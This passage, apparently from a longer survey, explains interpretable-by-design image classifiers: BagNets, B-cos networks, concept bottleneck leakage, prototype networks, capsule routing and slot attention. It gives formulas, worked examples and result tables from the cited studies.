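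The terms of the sum form a heatmap in which each value depends only on the pixels of its own patch. In an ordinary CNN, a position in the last layer may depend on much of the image, so a bright spot there is harder to trace to particular pixels. In the BagNet heatmaps, the strongest evidence for the tench, a large fish, was often fingers against a greenish background, because photographs of tench usually show someone holding up their catch. Text was the main evidence for book jackets, so T-shirts with writing were easily mistaken for books.

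To make these discoveries, Brendel and Bethge had to compare the highest-scoring patches from many photographs and guess what those patches had in common. The heatmap alone would not have been enough, because it shows where the fingers are but not that fingers are what matters. The formula makes the last step of the computation transparent, but h is still a deep network that nobody has explained. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this and use "interpretability" only for the way the evidence from patches is combined.

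### What BagNets suggested about ordinary CNNs

A BagNet cannot detect whether a bicycle's wheels are attached to a frame, so five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Its accuracy therefore shows that much of ImageNet can be classified correctly without recognising whole shapes. Ordinary CNNs may not work this way, so Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of the same strategy in them.

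One test uses a property that follows from the formula. If δ₁ and δ₂ are changes to two parts of an image more than a patch-width apart, then for a BagNet

S(x) − S(x + δ₁ + δ₂) = [S(x) − S(x + δ₁)] + [S(x) − S(x + δ₂)]

When a network's output is a sum of separate parts, the effect of changing two parts is the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. To test how nearly this holds in ordinary CNNs, patches of photographs were masked one at a time and then all together, and the combined effect was compared with the sum of the separate effects. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. In deeper and more accurate networks, they interacted more.

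In another test, the researchers used BagNet heatmaps to choose which parts of a photograph to hide from a different network. They masked the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8×8 pixels, about an eighth of the image, and recorded the average probability the network then gave to its original answer. As in the deletion test, a lower probability is better. DeepLIFT is an attribution method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference image.

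| Network tested | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Heatmap from the 17-pixel BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.580 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

The BagNet heatmaps did better than the other two methods on every network, even though those methods had full access to the network being tested and the BagNet had none. Ordinary CNNs evidently rely on many of the same image regions as the BagNet. The result may also reflect noise in gradient-based maps, and two networks can rely on the same region for different reasons. The evidence for a shared strategy is strongest for VGG-16. The deeper networks lost less confidence after the masking, which suggests that they also use relations between distant parts.

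### How a B-cos network works

BagNets get a readable sum by giving up all interaction between distant patches. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, found a way to write the output as a sum without this restriction. For an input x and weights w, an ordinary unit's weighted sum is

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

The cosine is 1 if the input and the weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the result by an extra power of the cosine:

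output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

If B is 1, only the length of the weights changes. If B is 2, a poor match between input and weights counts for much less. Suppose the input has length 10 and two units match it with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3.

| Cosine | Output with B = 1 | Output with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |

The better-matched unit was three times as active as the other and is now nine times as active. Neither unit's activation can exceed 10, the length of the input, and it reaches 10 only if the unit's weights line up perfectly with the input. Training raises the correct class's score, so it also turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

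The extra factor is just a number once the image is fixed. One can therefore treat the first unit as an ordinary linear unit whose weights are 0.9ŵ, and the second as one whose weights are 0.3ŵ. The same applies in the next layer. Suppose a unit there receives 8.1 and 0.9 as inputs and has weights 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum is 5.58 and the cosine is about 0.685, so the output is 3.82. Of this, 3.33 comes from the first unit and 0.49 from the second. Each of these amounts can be divided further among the pixels. Multiplying the adjusted weights of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x), and the whole network becomes

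y = W(x) x

The contribution of pixel value xᵢ to class c is W_cᵢ(x) · xᵢ, and these contributions add up exactly to the class score. B-cos networks receive three extra colour channels, 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b, because a black pixel would otherwise be zero in every channel and could never contribute.

A ReLU network with no constant terms also produces an exact sum. For any given image it reduces to a matrix multiplication, because each ReLU either passes its input on or replaces it with zero. In *B-cos GNNs*, which extends the method to networks that process graphs, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) point out that this matrix is generally not linked to the patterns in the input. B-cos adds pressure on the weights to resemble the input, which makes a row of W(x) look like the object when displayed as an image.

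### Localisation scores and what they cost

To test the contribution maps, Böhle and colleagues put nine photographs of different classes into a 3×3 grid and measured what share of the positive evidence for each class fell in that class's photograph. An even spread would score 11%. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to transformers and tested them on 2×2 grids, where an even spread would score 25%. The table compares the built-in maps with integrated gradients applied to ordinary versions of the same networks, and gives the change in accuracy relative to those versions.

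| B-cos network | ImageNet accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Localisation, built-in map | Localisation, integrated gradients on ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | −0.8 | 92.1% | 23.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% | 23.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% | 39.8% |
| ViT-Base | 74.4% | −0.9 | 74.6% | 42.1% |
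| ViT-Base with four convolutional layers first | 77.1% | +0.3 | 86.5% | 42.0% |

Localisation improves greatly for every network, and the ResNet, the DenseNet and the larger transformers lose little accuracy. ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-Tiny lose much more. Böhle and colleagues note that the training recipe for ConvNeXt had been tuned for the ordinary version. They also reported in 2022 that B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run. B-cos networks don't always have to be trained from scratch. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted pretrained CNNs and ViTs instead. The converted networks were about as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch, were often more accurate, and needed a fraction of the training.

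The CNN and ViT scores can't be compared directly because the grids differ, but the last two rows of the table come from the same test. In those rows, adding four convolutional layers at the start of the transformer raised localisation by 12 points. Across four model sizes, the gain was 12 to 17 points. Böhle and colleagues suggest that attention then works on more meaningful inputs and is less likely to mix patches that look alike but belong to different things. This is one of the clearer benefits of convolution for interpretability, but it applies only to the built-in maps. With integrated gradients on the ordinary transformers, the extra layers changed localisation by less than one point at every size.

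The grid test is also easier than it may seem. The researchers built the grids from photographs that the network classified correctly and with the most confidence. A map scores 100% if all its evidence falls within the right photograph, even if that evidence is spread evenly over the bird, the branch and the sky. Grad-CAM also did well on this test, although its maps are much coarser.

### An exact sum is not a prediction

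The matrix W(x) changes with every image, even if only one pixel differs. *SIC* (2025), which builds an image classifier on B-cos networks, acknowledges this dependence but defends the maps as faithful. Its argument holds W(x) fixed while explaining a single input.

For example, a unit with B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4) outputs 5, because the input lines up exactly with the weights. The two inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 2.44, to 2.56, rather than by 1.8, because the remaining input no longer lines up with the weights and the cosine drops to 0.8. The contributions add up to the score the network produced, but they don't show what the score would have been without a given pixel. In a BagNet, by contrast, the evidence from a patch stays the same when the rest of the image changes.

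The sum also has to include everything that affects the score. A map of pixel contributions leaves out the constants (biases) in a network's layers. When Böhle and colleagues kept these constants in small B-cos ResNets, the constants accounted for most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes with some types of normalisation. They therefore removed the constants from their CNNs. Their ViTs still add position vectors, so pixel contributions alone do not fully account for the output of these networks.

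Some of the networks without constants learned to produce their own from the edge of the image, which is always present. They used the edge to add a large positive amount to every class score, then used the object's features to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The contribution maps showed this accurately, with bright bands along the top edge of every photograph, but the explanation was unhelpful. Böhle and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the training targets so that the network had no reason to push the scores of wrong classes far below zero. The architecture did not change, so the readability of the maps also depended on the training objective.

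### Grids on chest X-rays

Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when they applied the method to medical images in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*. A strong grid pattern covered the contribution maps. They trace it to strided convolutions, which keep only every second position of a layer. If a fine pattern alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second value gives all ones or all zeros, depending on the starting position. This effect, called aliasing, distorts the activations and therefore W(x), so the grid reflects something that really happens in the network.

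The researchers replaced the strided convolutions with BlurPool and ASAP, two kinds of downsampling that first remove fine patterns, and the grids disappeared. To measure whether the maps had improved, they used X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Version | Accuracy | Share of positive evidence inside the boxes | Overlap between map and boxes |
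|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 80.5% | 24.1% | 4.7% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | 79.2% | 20.1% | 10.6% |
| B-cos with ASAP | 79.9% | 21.1% | 9.6% |

The overlap doubled, but a smaller share of the evidence was inside the boxes. The overlap score counts only pixels at least half as strong as the map's strongest pixel. A grid of isolated bright points leaves few such pixels, so smoothing the map may increase the overlap without moving evidence into the boxes. Both scores rose with a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, but the overlap was still only about 2%. Arya and colleagues report that the boxes cover about 12% of the image, so even the original ResNet map had only about twice as much evidence inside them as a uniform map would.

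The effect on diagnosis was mixed as well. The ordinary ResNet-50 was more accurate, at 83.5%, but it detected only 50.6% of pneumonia cases, while the B-cos version detected 74.8%. On a second dataset with 14 types of abnormality, removing the grids from the B-cos ResNet lowered its mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the positive cases, from 53.5% to about 48%. The cleaner maps are easier to look at, but these measurements don't establish that they indicate disease more reliably.

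### Are the units any clearer?

The contribution maps can explain any unit in a B-cos network, not just the output. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues used them to show units in a DenseNet that responded to wheels, faces or eyes in many colours and sizes. They checked the 100 images that activated each unit most and found that the maps reliably highlighted that object. Several other units responded to watermarks, which may help identify a class if only some classes have them. These are good examples, but the researchers chose them by hand, and InceptionV1, a conventional network, has clear units too.

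The B-cos design does not require a unit to have one meaning. If a unit's weights point halfway between two unrelated features, its cosine with each is about 0.71. With B = 2, either feature alone then produces half the maximum response. An ordinary unit would give 71%, so B-cos discourages mixed units but doesn't rule them out. Each unit in the 2022 ImageNet networks could also output the larger of two B-cos responses, and the two sets of weights could match quite different patterns.

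In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) tried to make units readable by assigning them to classes. In their larger experiments, the last layer of the CNN has about six channels per class, and each class score is the average of its channels over all positions. They prove that averaging a class's channels gives the same map as Grad-CAM. The proof is correct but follows almost directly from the design, and it doesn't show that either map is faithful. They also limit how much each layer can change a channel, but small changes can add up over 24 layers, so an early channel may have little to do with the class it later represents. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a well-trained ResNet-18. The evidence for clearer units is weak because they did not compare the network with B-cos networks or test whether people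 understood its channels.

The best evidence on the units of B-cos networks comes from *FaCT*, by Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025). They object that a B-cos map highlights important pixels without showing which concepts the network used, so they insert a sparse autoencoder into the network. In the last block of a ResNet-50, for example, the autoencoder describes each position using at most 16 of 16,384 learned features, which they call concepts.

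An explanation based on an ordinary SAE misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In FaCT, the later layers receive only the reconstruction, so the network can't use anything the concepts leave out. The SAE has no constant terms, and the B-cos layers around it allow two exact sums:

class score = Σ contributions of concepts

concept activation = Σ contributions of pixels

Building the output as a sum of concept contributions lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points. In one example, the network mistook a basketball photograph for volleyball. The ordinary B-cos maps for the two classes did not make the reason clear, but the concept contributions showed that balls, jerseys and bare limbs had counted towards both classes.

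To measure whether a concept responds to the same thing in different images, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the features of DINOv2. For each image I, they average these features over the pixels, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the concept, which gives a vector e(I). A concept's consistency is the average similarity between these vectors for different images, with more weight on images that activate the concept strongly:

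consistency = Σ s(I) s(J) cos(e(I), e(J))

where s(I) is the concept's share of activation on image I and the sum runs over pairs of different images. The final score subtracts the consistency of a random concept, so zero means no better than chance. The B-cos network's own channels scored 0.09, and the concepts scored 0.37. The same pattern appeared in a DenseNet, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.39 in one layer, and in a ViT.

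Human ratings agreed with this measure. In one study, 38 volunteers saw ten strongly activating images for each concept or channel, together with contribution maps, and rated how interpretable it was on a five-point scale. They rated the concepts far higher than the channels, in both early and late layers. For some early-layer concepts that were hard to understand from photographs alone, the contribution maps raised the average rating by about half a point. However, ratings are weaker evidence than predictions, because Colin and colleagues found that people can feel confident about features they locate badly.

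A channel in a B-cos network can therefore have an exact map of pixel contributions and still respond to unrelated things. The improvement from 0.09 to 0.37 came from the SAE, which researchers can also apply to ordinary networks. The B-cos layers made it possible to trace each concept exactly to the pixels and the output. It is unclear whether B-cos training makes channels any more consistent than those of an ordinary CNN. The concepts also scored higher than the channels of an ordinary ResNet-50, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a different attribution method for that network, and the consistency score depends on the attribution maps.

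Knowing each concept's exact contribution also doesn't guarantee that the important concepts are understandable. Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the class score faster than deleting them by other rankings, which supports using contribution as a measure of importance. But in an early block, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts contributed to the decision for every photograph, so knowing their exact share of a score does little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

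## Do layers meant to hold concepts, parts or objects really hold them?

The concepts in FaCT came from a sparse autoencoder, and people had to work out afterwards what each one meant. Other designers decide in advance that a layer will hold named concepts, typical parts or separate objects, and train the network to use it that way. But training only pushes the network to reduce its error, which it can often do while using the layer for something else.

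### Why a network needs some bias to find the right factors

There is a strong theoretical argument that some kind of structure is necessary. Suppose a few independent factors, such as an object's size and colour, determine how an image looks. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one entry in the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can be sure of finding such a representation from unlabelled images alone (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2018).

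Let z be a list of two or more independent factors, so that p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d). The theorem establishes that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

almost everywhere. Every entry of f(z) therefore depends on every factor. For example, let size z₁ and hue z₂ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

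u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are also independent and have the same normal distribution. A process that starts from u₁ and u₂, recovers the size and hue, and then draws the picture produces the same collection of images as one that starts from size and hue. Someone who sees only the images has no reason to prefer size and hue to the mixtures.

To choose between them, a method needs a bias that suits the data. This supports priors, but not necessarily architectural ones, because the bias could also come from the training objective, labels or the order of video frames. Locatello and colleagues also point out that real images may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit, so the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice.

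They then tested six methods meant to encourage disentanglement. All were variants of the variational autoencoder, which here compressed each image into ten numbers and rebuilt the image from them. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, with six settings of each method's main parameter and 50 random starting points per setting. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point.

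The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They took the settings that had scored best on one dataset and measure and used them on another dataset and measure. The result matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures don't always agree on which models are disentangled.

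Every model had the same convolutional architecture, so the experiment compares training objectives, not architectures. It does show that the bias from convolution was not enough to separate the factors reliably. The researchers did not test whether people find disentangled representations easier to understand.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The most direct way to supply the missing information is to label it. A concept bottleneck model has an encoder g, which turns an image x into scores for a list of concepts such as "has a hooked beak", and a second network f, which predicts the class from those scores:

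ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Training requires images labelled with both their concepts and their class. If the two networks learn together, training minimises

λ · (error on the concepts) + (error on the class)

where λ sets the importance of the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported that these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks at grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species. Users could also correct a wrong concept score and get a new prediction, which substantially improved accuracy. A radiologist who noticed that the model had missed a bone spur could set that score to 1.

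A score can contain more information than the concept it is named after. Suppose a model has to recognise four equally common animals and its only concept is "striped".

| Animal | Striped? | Model's score for "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Yes | 0.9 |
| Tiger | Yes | 0.7 |
| Lion | No | 0.3 |
| Horse | No | 0.1 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "yes", the model always identifies stripes correctly. But f can also use thresholds at 0.2 and 0.8 to identify all four animals, which would be impossible from knowing only whether each has stripes. If a user then confirms that a tiger is striped and sets its score to 1, the score rises above 0.8 and the model changes its answer from "tiger", which was correct, to "zebra".

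Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by comparing how much the score and the true concept reveal about the class:

leakage = I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, I is how much knowing the score or the concept reduces that uncertainty, and negative results count as zero. In the example, the class has 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the score removes both bits and knowing the true concept removes one, so the leakage is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

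Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and one with λ at 0.01. Both predicted all the concepts and classes perfectly. The researchers then replaced every concept score with the exact true value. The model with λ at 0.1 did as well as a class predictor trained on true concepts, but the other model's accuracy was 67.4 percentage points lower. High concept accuracy is therefore no evidence against leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage in their experiments but never eliminated it.

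Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the design has no real bottleneck, because training requires each score to contain its concept but doesn't forbid it to contain anything else. Their version adds a penalty

γ · Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the number that represents concept j, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Zebras and tigers would then both have to score 3. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with the version that has the strongest penalty. Leakage here is the share of the uncertainty about relevant but unlisted properties that the model's representation removes, beyond what the true concepts already remove.

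| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strong penalty | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| CUB (bird species) | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

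On the two shape datasets, the listed concepts are of little use for predicting the answer, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy must come almost entirely from information outside those concepts. The penalty removes this information completely. It is less effective on photographs, and on CIFAR-10 it lowers accuracy by three points while barely reducing the leakage. These models had only some of the available concepts, which encourages leakage, but concept lists are rarely complete in practice.

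### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that when a model's set of concepts is incomplete, some leakage is necessary for accuracy. It compares two models that had only 22 concepts for the 200 bird species in CUB. One had very little leakage, while the other had 500 extra unnamed units through which any information could pass.

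The model with extra units was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for the other, and it predicted the concepts almost equally well. Its accuracy also rose when users supplied correct concepts. This was due to a change in training, which added the error that the model makes when all its concepts have their true values:

L_int = error on the class after correcting every concept

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each bird species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of these, about as many as two low-leakage models trained from different starting points (4.45). Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.01.

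This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way. It doesn't show that the concepts explain the model's decisions, because most of the 26-point accuracy gain presumably comes from the unnamed units, which may have a large combined effect even if their individual weights are small. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain the task either, and that a partial explanation of an accurate model is more useful than one of an inaccurate model. That is a reasonable argument for using leaky models, but a user who reads only the concept scores still won't see everything that affects the model's decisions.

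In another experiment, he took an ordinary network with no concept layer and set 22 of its units to the true concept values during part of the training. Although he never trained these units to predict the concepts, they learned to do so, with an average score of about 81% on a measure where chance is 50%. The labels and the training procedure were enough to give the units a meaning, without a special layer.

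The defence gives two conditions for "benign" leakage. The unnamed part of the representation should contain the relevant information that the concepts lack, and information about each concept should be in the part that changes when a user corrects it. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can still do arbitrarily large harm when the second condition holds exactly and the first comes arbitrarily close to holding. The correction changes the concept but not the unnamed part, so f may receive a combination that didn't occur in training. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote the new study, had already warned that the conditions alone don't guarantee that corrections help.

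Verghese and colleagues also tested what happens when a user corrects only some of the concepts, as a busy person would. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In models trained with L_int, correcting every concept usually helped. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

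They reduced this with another training term, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in error fell by 92.6%. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were small on average even before this repair, so the high percentage makes the problem sound worse than it was. Still, a user who corrects three concepts and stops can't assume the prediction has improved.

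### Prototypes that look alike to the network

Concept labels are expensive. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which doesn't need them because it trains using only the class of each image. It compares parts of an image with parts of training images, much as a birdwatcher might say that a bird's head looks like a clay-colored sparrow's.

A CNN first turns the image into a 7×7 grid of vectors. The network also has ten learned vectors per class, called prototypes. For each prototype p, it finds the grid vector z that is closest and computes

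s(p) = max over z of log[ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the distance is small and approaches zero as the distance grows. In one of the paper's examples, a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is very small, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The class scores are weighted sums of the similarities.

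Training pulls the vectors of each class toward that class's prototypes and away from the prototypes of other classes. The researchers then replace each prototype with the nearest grid vector from a training image of the same class, so they can display it as a piece of a real photograph. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to the same CNNs without prototypes. The final sum is as easy to follow as a BagNet's. But the similarity depends on distances between vectors that a deep network computes, and two patches with similar vectors may not look similar to a person.

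Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this by changing bird photographs in two ways. In one test, they altered selected pixels by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, too little for people to see, so that a prototype would match a different part of the bird. The network then matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach more strongly than it had originally matched it to the head, and still named the species correctly. The researchers produced such examples with three different CNNs.

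Most neural networks are vulnerable to deliberate changes like these, so the other test is more worrying. The researchers applied strong JPEG compression to the images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources, and trained new networks. They then tested the networks on compressed and uncompressed versions of the same photograph, which look nearly the same to people. The uncompressed version scored much lower on similarity to the main prototype. The networks had learned to use traces of compression as a clue to the species, even though the explanation still displayed a patch of bird.

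Any network might learn this shortcut from such data. The problem is that the built-in explanation failed to reveal it. A person who saw a matching wing would conclude that the wing was the reason. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results mainly as examples and as a call for caution, not a reason to abandon prototypes. They also report that adversarial training and varied training images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

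Whether people can use the explanations is a separate question. In 2022, Kim and colleagues introduced HIVE, a framework for testing visual explanations on people, which *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) credits with highlighting problems in how people interpret such explanations. They mainly found that explanations made people more inclined to trust a prediction, even a wrong one, and did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. This is a particular danger for prototype networks, because they always return the nearest match and two birds nearly always resemble each other in some way.

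The network that supplies the vectors also matters. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two examples where a ProtoPNet built on DINOv2 matched its prototypes mostly to the background. The paper's own method, built on the same transformer, picked out the head, wings, tail and legs. Two examples can't show how common this problem is, but they suggest that a prototype layer does not produce meaningful parts by itself.

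Researchers have proposed many other repairs. *OPAL* (2026) reviews networks that arrange prototypes in a tree, merge redundant ones or separate colour from shape, and notes that those separating colour from shape rely on another model to find the parts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a prototype that responds to more than one thing. One such split produced a prototype for a red wing with a leg and another for a leg alone. Accuracy fell as the number of splits increased, so the mixed prototypes had apparently been useful to the network.

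### Capsules that don't form trees

Capsule networks aim to represent how parts make up a whole. A capsule is a group of units whose activations form a vector. The vector's length should indicate how likely a certain part or object is to be present, and its direction should describe properties such as position and angle. If the design works, the active capsules and their connections form a tree for each image, with the capsules for an eye and a mouth, for example, connected to the capsule for a face.

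The connections come from a procedure called routing by agreement. Each lower capsule uᵢ makes a prediction, or vote, for each higher capsule j by multiplying its vector by a learned matrix:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

A softmax over the higher capsules turns the routing scores bᵢⱼ into weights cᵢⱼ that sum to one for each lower capsule. The higher capsule vⱼ is the weighted sum of its votes, rescaled to a length below 1. The network then increases the score of every vote that agrees with the result, and repeats the process a few times:

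vⱼ = g( Σ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ ), then bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Suppose an eye capsule begins with equal weights of 0.5 for "face" and "house". If its vote agrees with the face capsule by 0.8 and with the house capsule by 0, the weight for "face" rises to about 0.69. More of the mouth capsule's vote would also go to "face", and further rounds would strengthen both connections.

In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues looked for these trees in 121 versions of the architecture. In their main example, they trained ten networks on handwritten digits. Each network had four layers of 16 capsules and a final layer of ten, one for each digit. If the trees described the images, a capsule should connect to different higher capsules depending on the image's content. They measured how much these connection weights changed from image to image and converted this into an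 effective number of destinations per capsule.

| Layer | Effective destinations per capsule | Possible destinations | Dead capsules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 16 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.72 | 16 | 7% |
| 3 | 1.79 | 16 | 56% |
| 4 | 3.78 | 10 | 63% |

In the second and third layers, most capsules sent their output to nearly the same place regardless of the image. Many capsules in the later layers were dead, meaning almost inactive for every image. In the first layer, all 16 capsules were active for every image, so none could indicate whether a part was present. Rotating or stretching a digit also changed the lengths of the vectors, although it was supposed to change only their directions.

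Routing varied even less on the photographs of CIFAR-10 than on digits, although the photographs contain much more to describe. The small number of distinct parts in digits might still explain some of the digit results. Mitterreiter and colleagues also propose an explanation for the dead capsules. The training signal for a capsule's matrix is proportional to the capsule's activation, and the signal for its activation is proportional to the matrix, so once both are close to zero, neither can recover. Fixing all the routing weights at the same value, which removes the tree, improved accuracy.

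The original capsule design has a layer for parts and a rule for combining them, but the trained network makes little use of either. The study covers the original routing method, so its conclusion may not extend to every kind of capsule. The researchers expect other softmax-based methods to have similar problems, and they list many alternatives, such as attention-based routing. At the time, the best capsule network they knew of reached about 60% accuracy on ImageNet, while the best CNNs and transformers reached about 90%.

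### Slots that compete for pixels

Slot attention has the simpler goal of dividing an image into objects without using labels. The network has a fixed number of vectors, called slots, and each should come to represent one object or the background. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) explains that all slots use the same format and that any slot can represent any part of the image.

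A CNN first gives every position i a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and each slot j has a query qⱼ. In a standard transformer, the softmax runs over positions, so two queries can both take all their information from the same patch. Slot attention applies it over the slots instead:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qⱼ · kᵢ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qₗ · kᵢ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The shares of each position therefore add up to one. If two slots score 2 and 0 at some position, they receive 88% and 12% of it. If the first score rises to 3, the shares become 95% and 5%, so one slot can gain only at another's expense. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the values:

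uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ vᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

A small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot, and the process repeats several times. During training, a decoder rebuilds the image from the slots, which encourages them to represent different parts of the image.

The rule makes slots compete but doesn't define an object, so a slot could just as well take a patch of one colour or a region of the background. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) reports that existing slot methods lack high-level information about what things are and are too sensitive to low-level features. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on natural images divide them into regions that don't match the objects.

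The methods that do work on photographs rely on additional information. *QASA* (2026) describes a well-known example, DINOSAUR, in which the slots reconstruct the features of a pretrained network instead of the pixels. These features tend to be similar across an object even when its colours vary. For video, *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists methods that use motion and depth as clues, since the parts of an object usually move together. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues would lead us to expect this need for additional information. Competition between slots is a bias, but it is too weak to single out objects in complex images without further information from the data or from another network's training.

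In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask whether slots are still the best way to separate objects. They compared three slot methods with two segmentation models, which outline the objects in an image directly. The test images were artificial scenes with realistic objects, 3 to 10 per scene in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. The grouping score measures whether pixels of the same object are grouped together, and the outline score measures how well each object overlaps with its best-matching region.

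| Method | MOVi-C, grouping | MOVi-C, outline | MOVi-E, grouping | MOVi-E, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR (slots) | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR (slots) | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (segmentation) | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (segmentation) | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models are clearly better, especially at outlining objects in crowded scenes. The comparison shows that someone who only wants a separate representation of each object can get one by cutting out the objects first and giving them to an ordinary network one at a time. It doesn't show that slots are a poor way to discover objects, because the segmentation models learned from images in which the objects were outlined, whereas slot methods are supposed to discover objects without such help.

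Rubinstein and colleagues tried this on photographs with misleading backgrounds. On one difficult test, an ordinary classifier reached 78.5% accuracy with regions from HQES and 71.5% with regions from the fine-tuned DINOSAUR. Choosing the region that contains the relevant object remains a problem. One of their two selection rules uses the correct answer, so it helps measure the quality of the regions but can't be used in practice. They also point out that there is little evidence for other claimed benefits of object-centric methods, such as learning from fewer examples.

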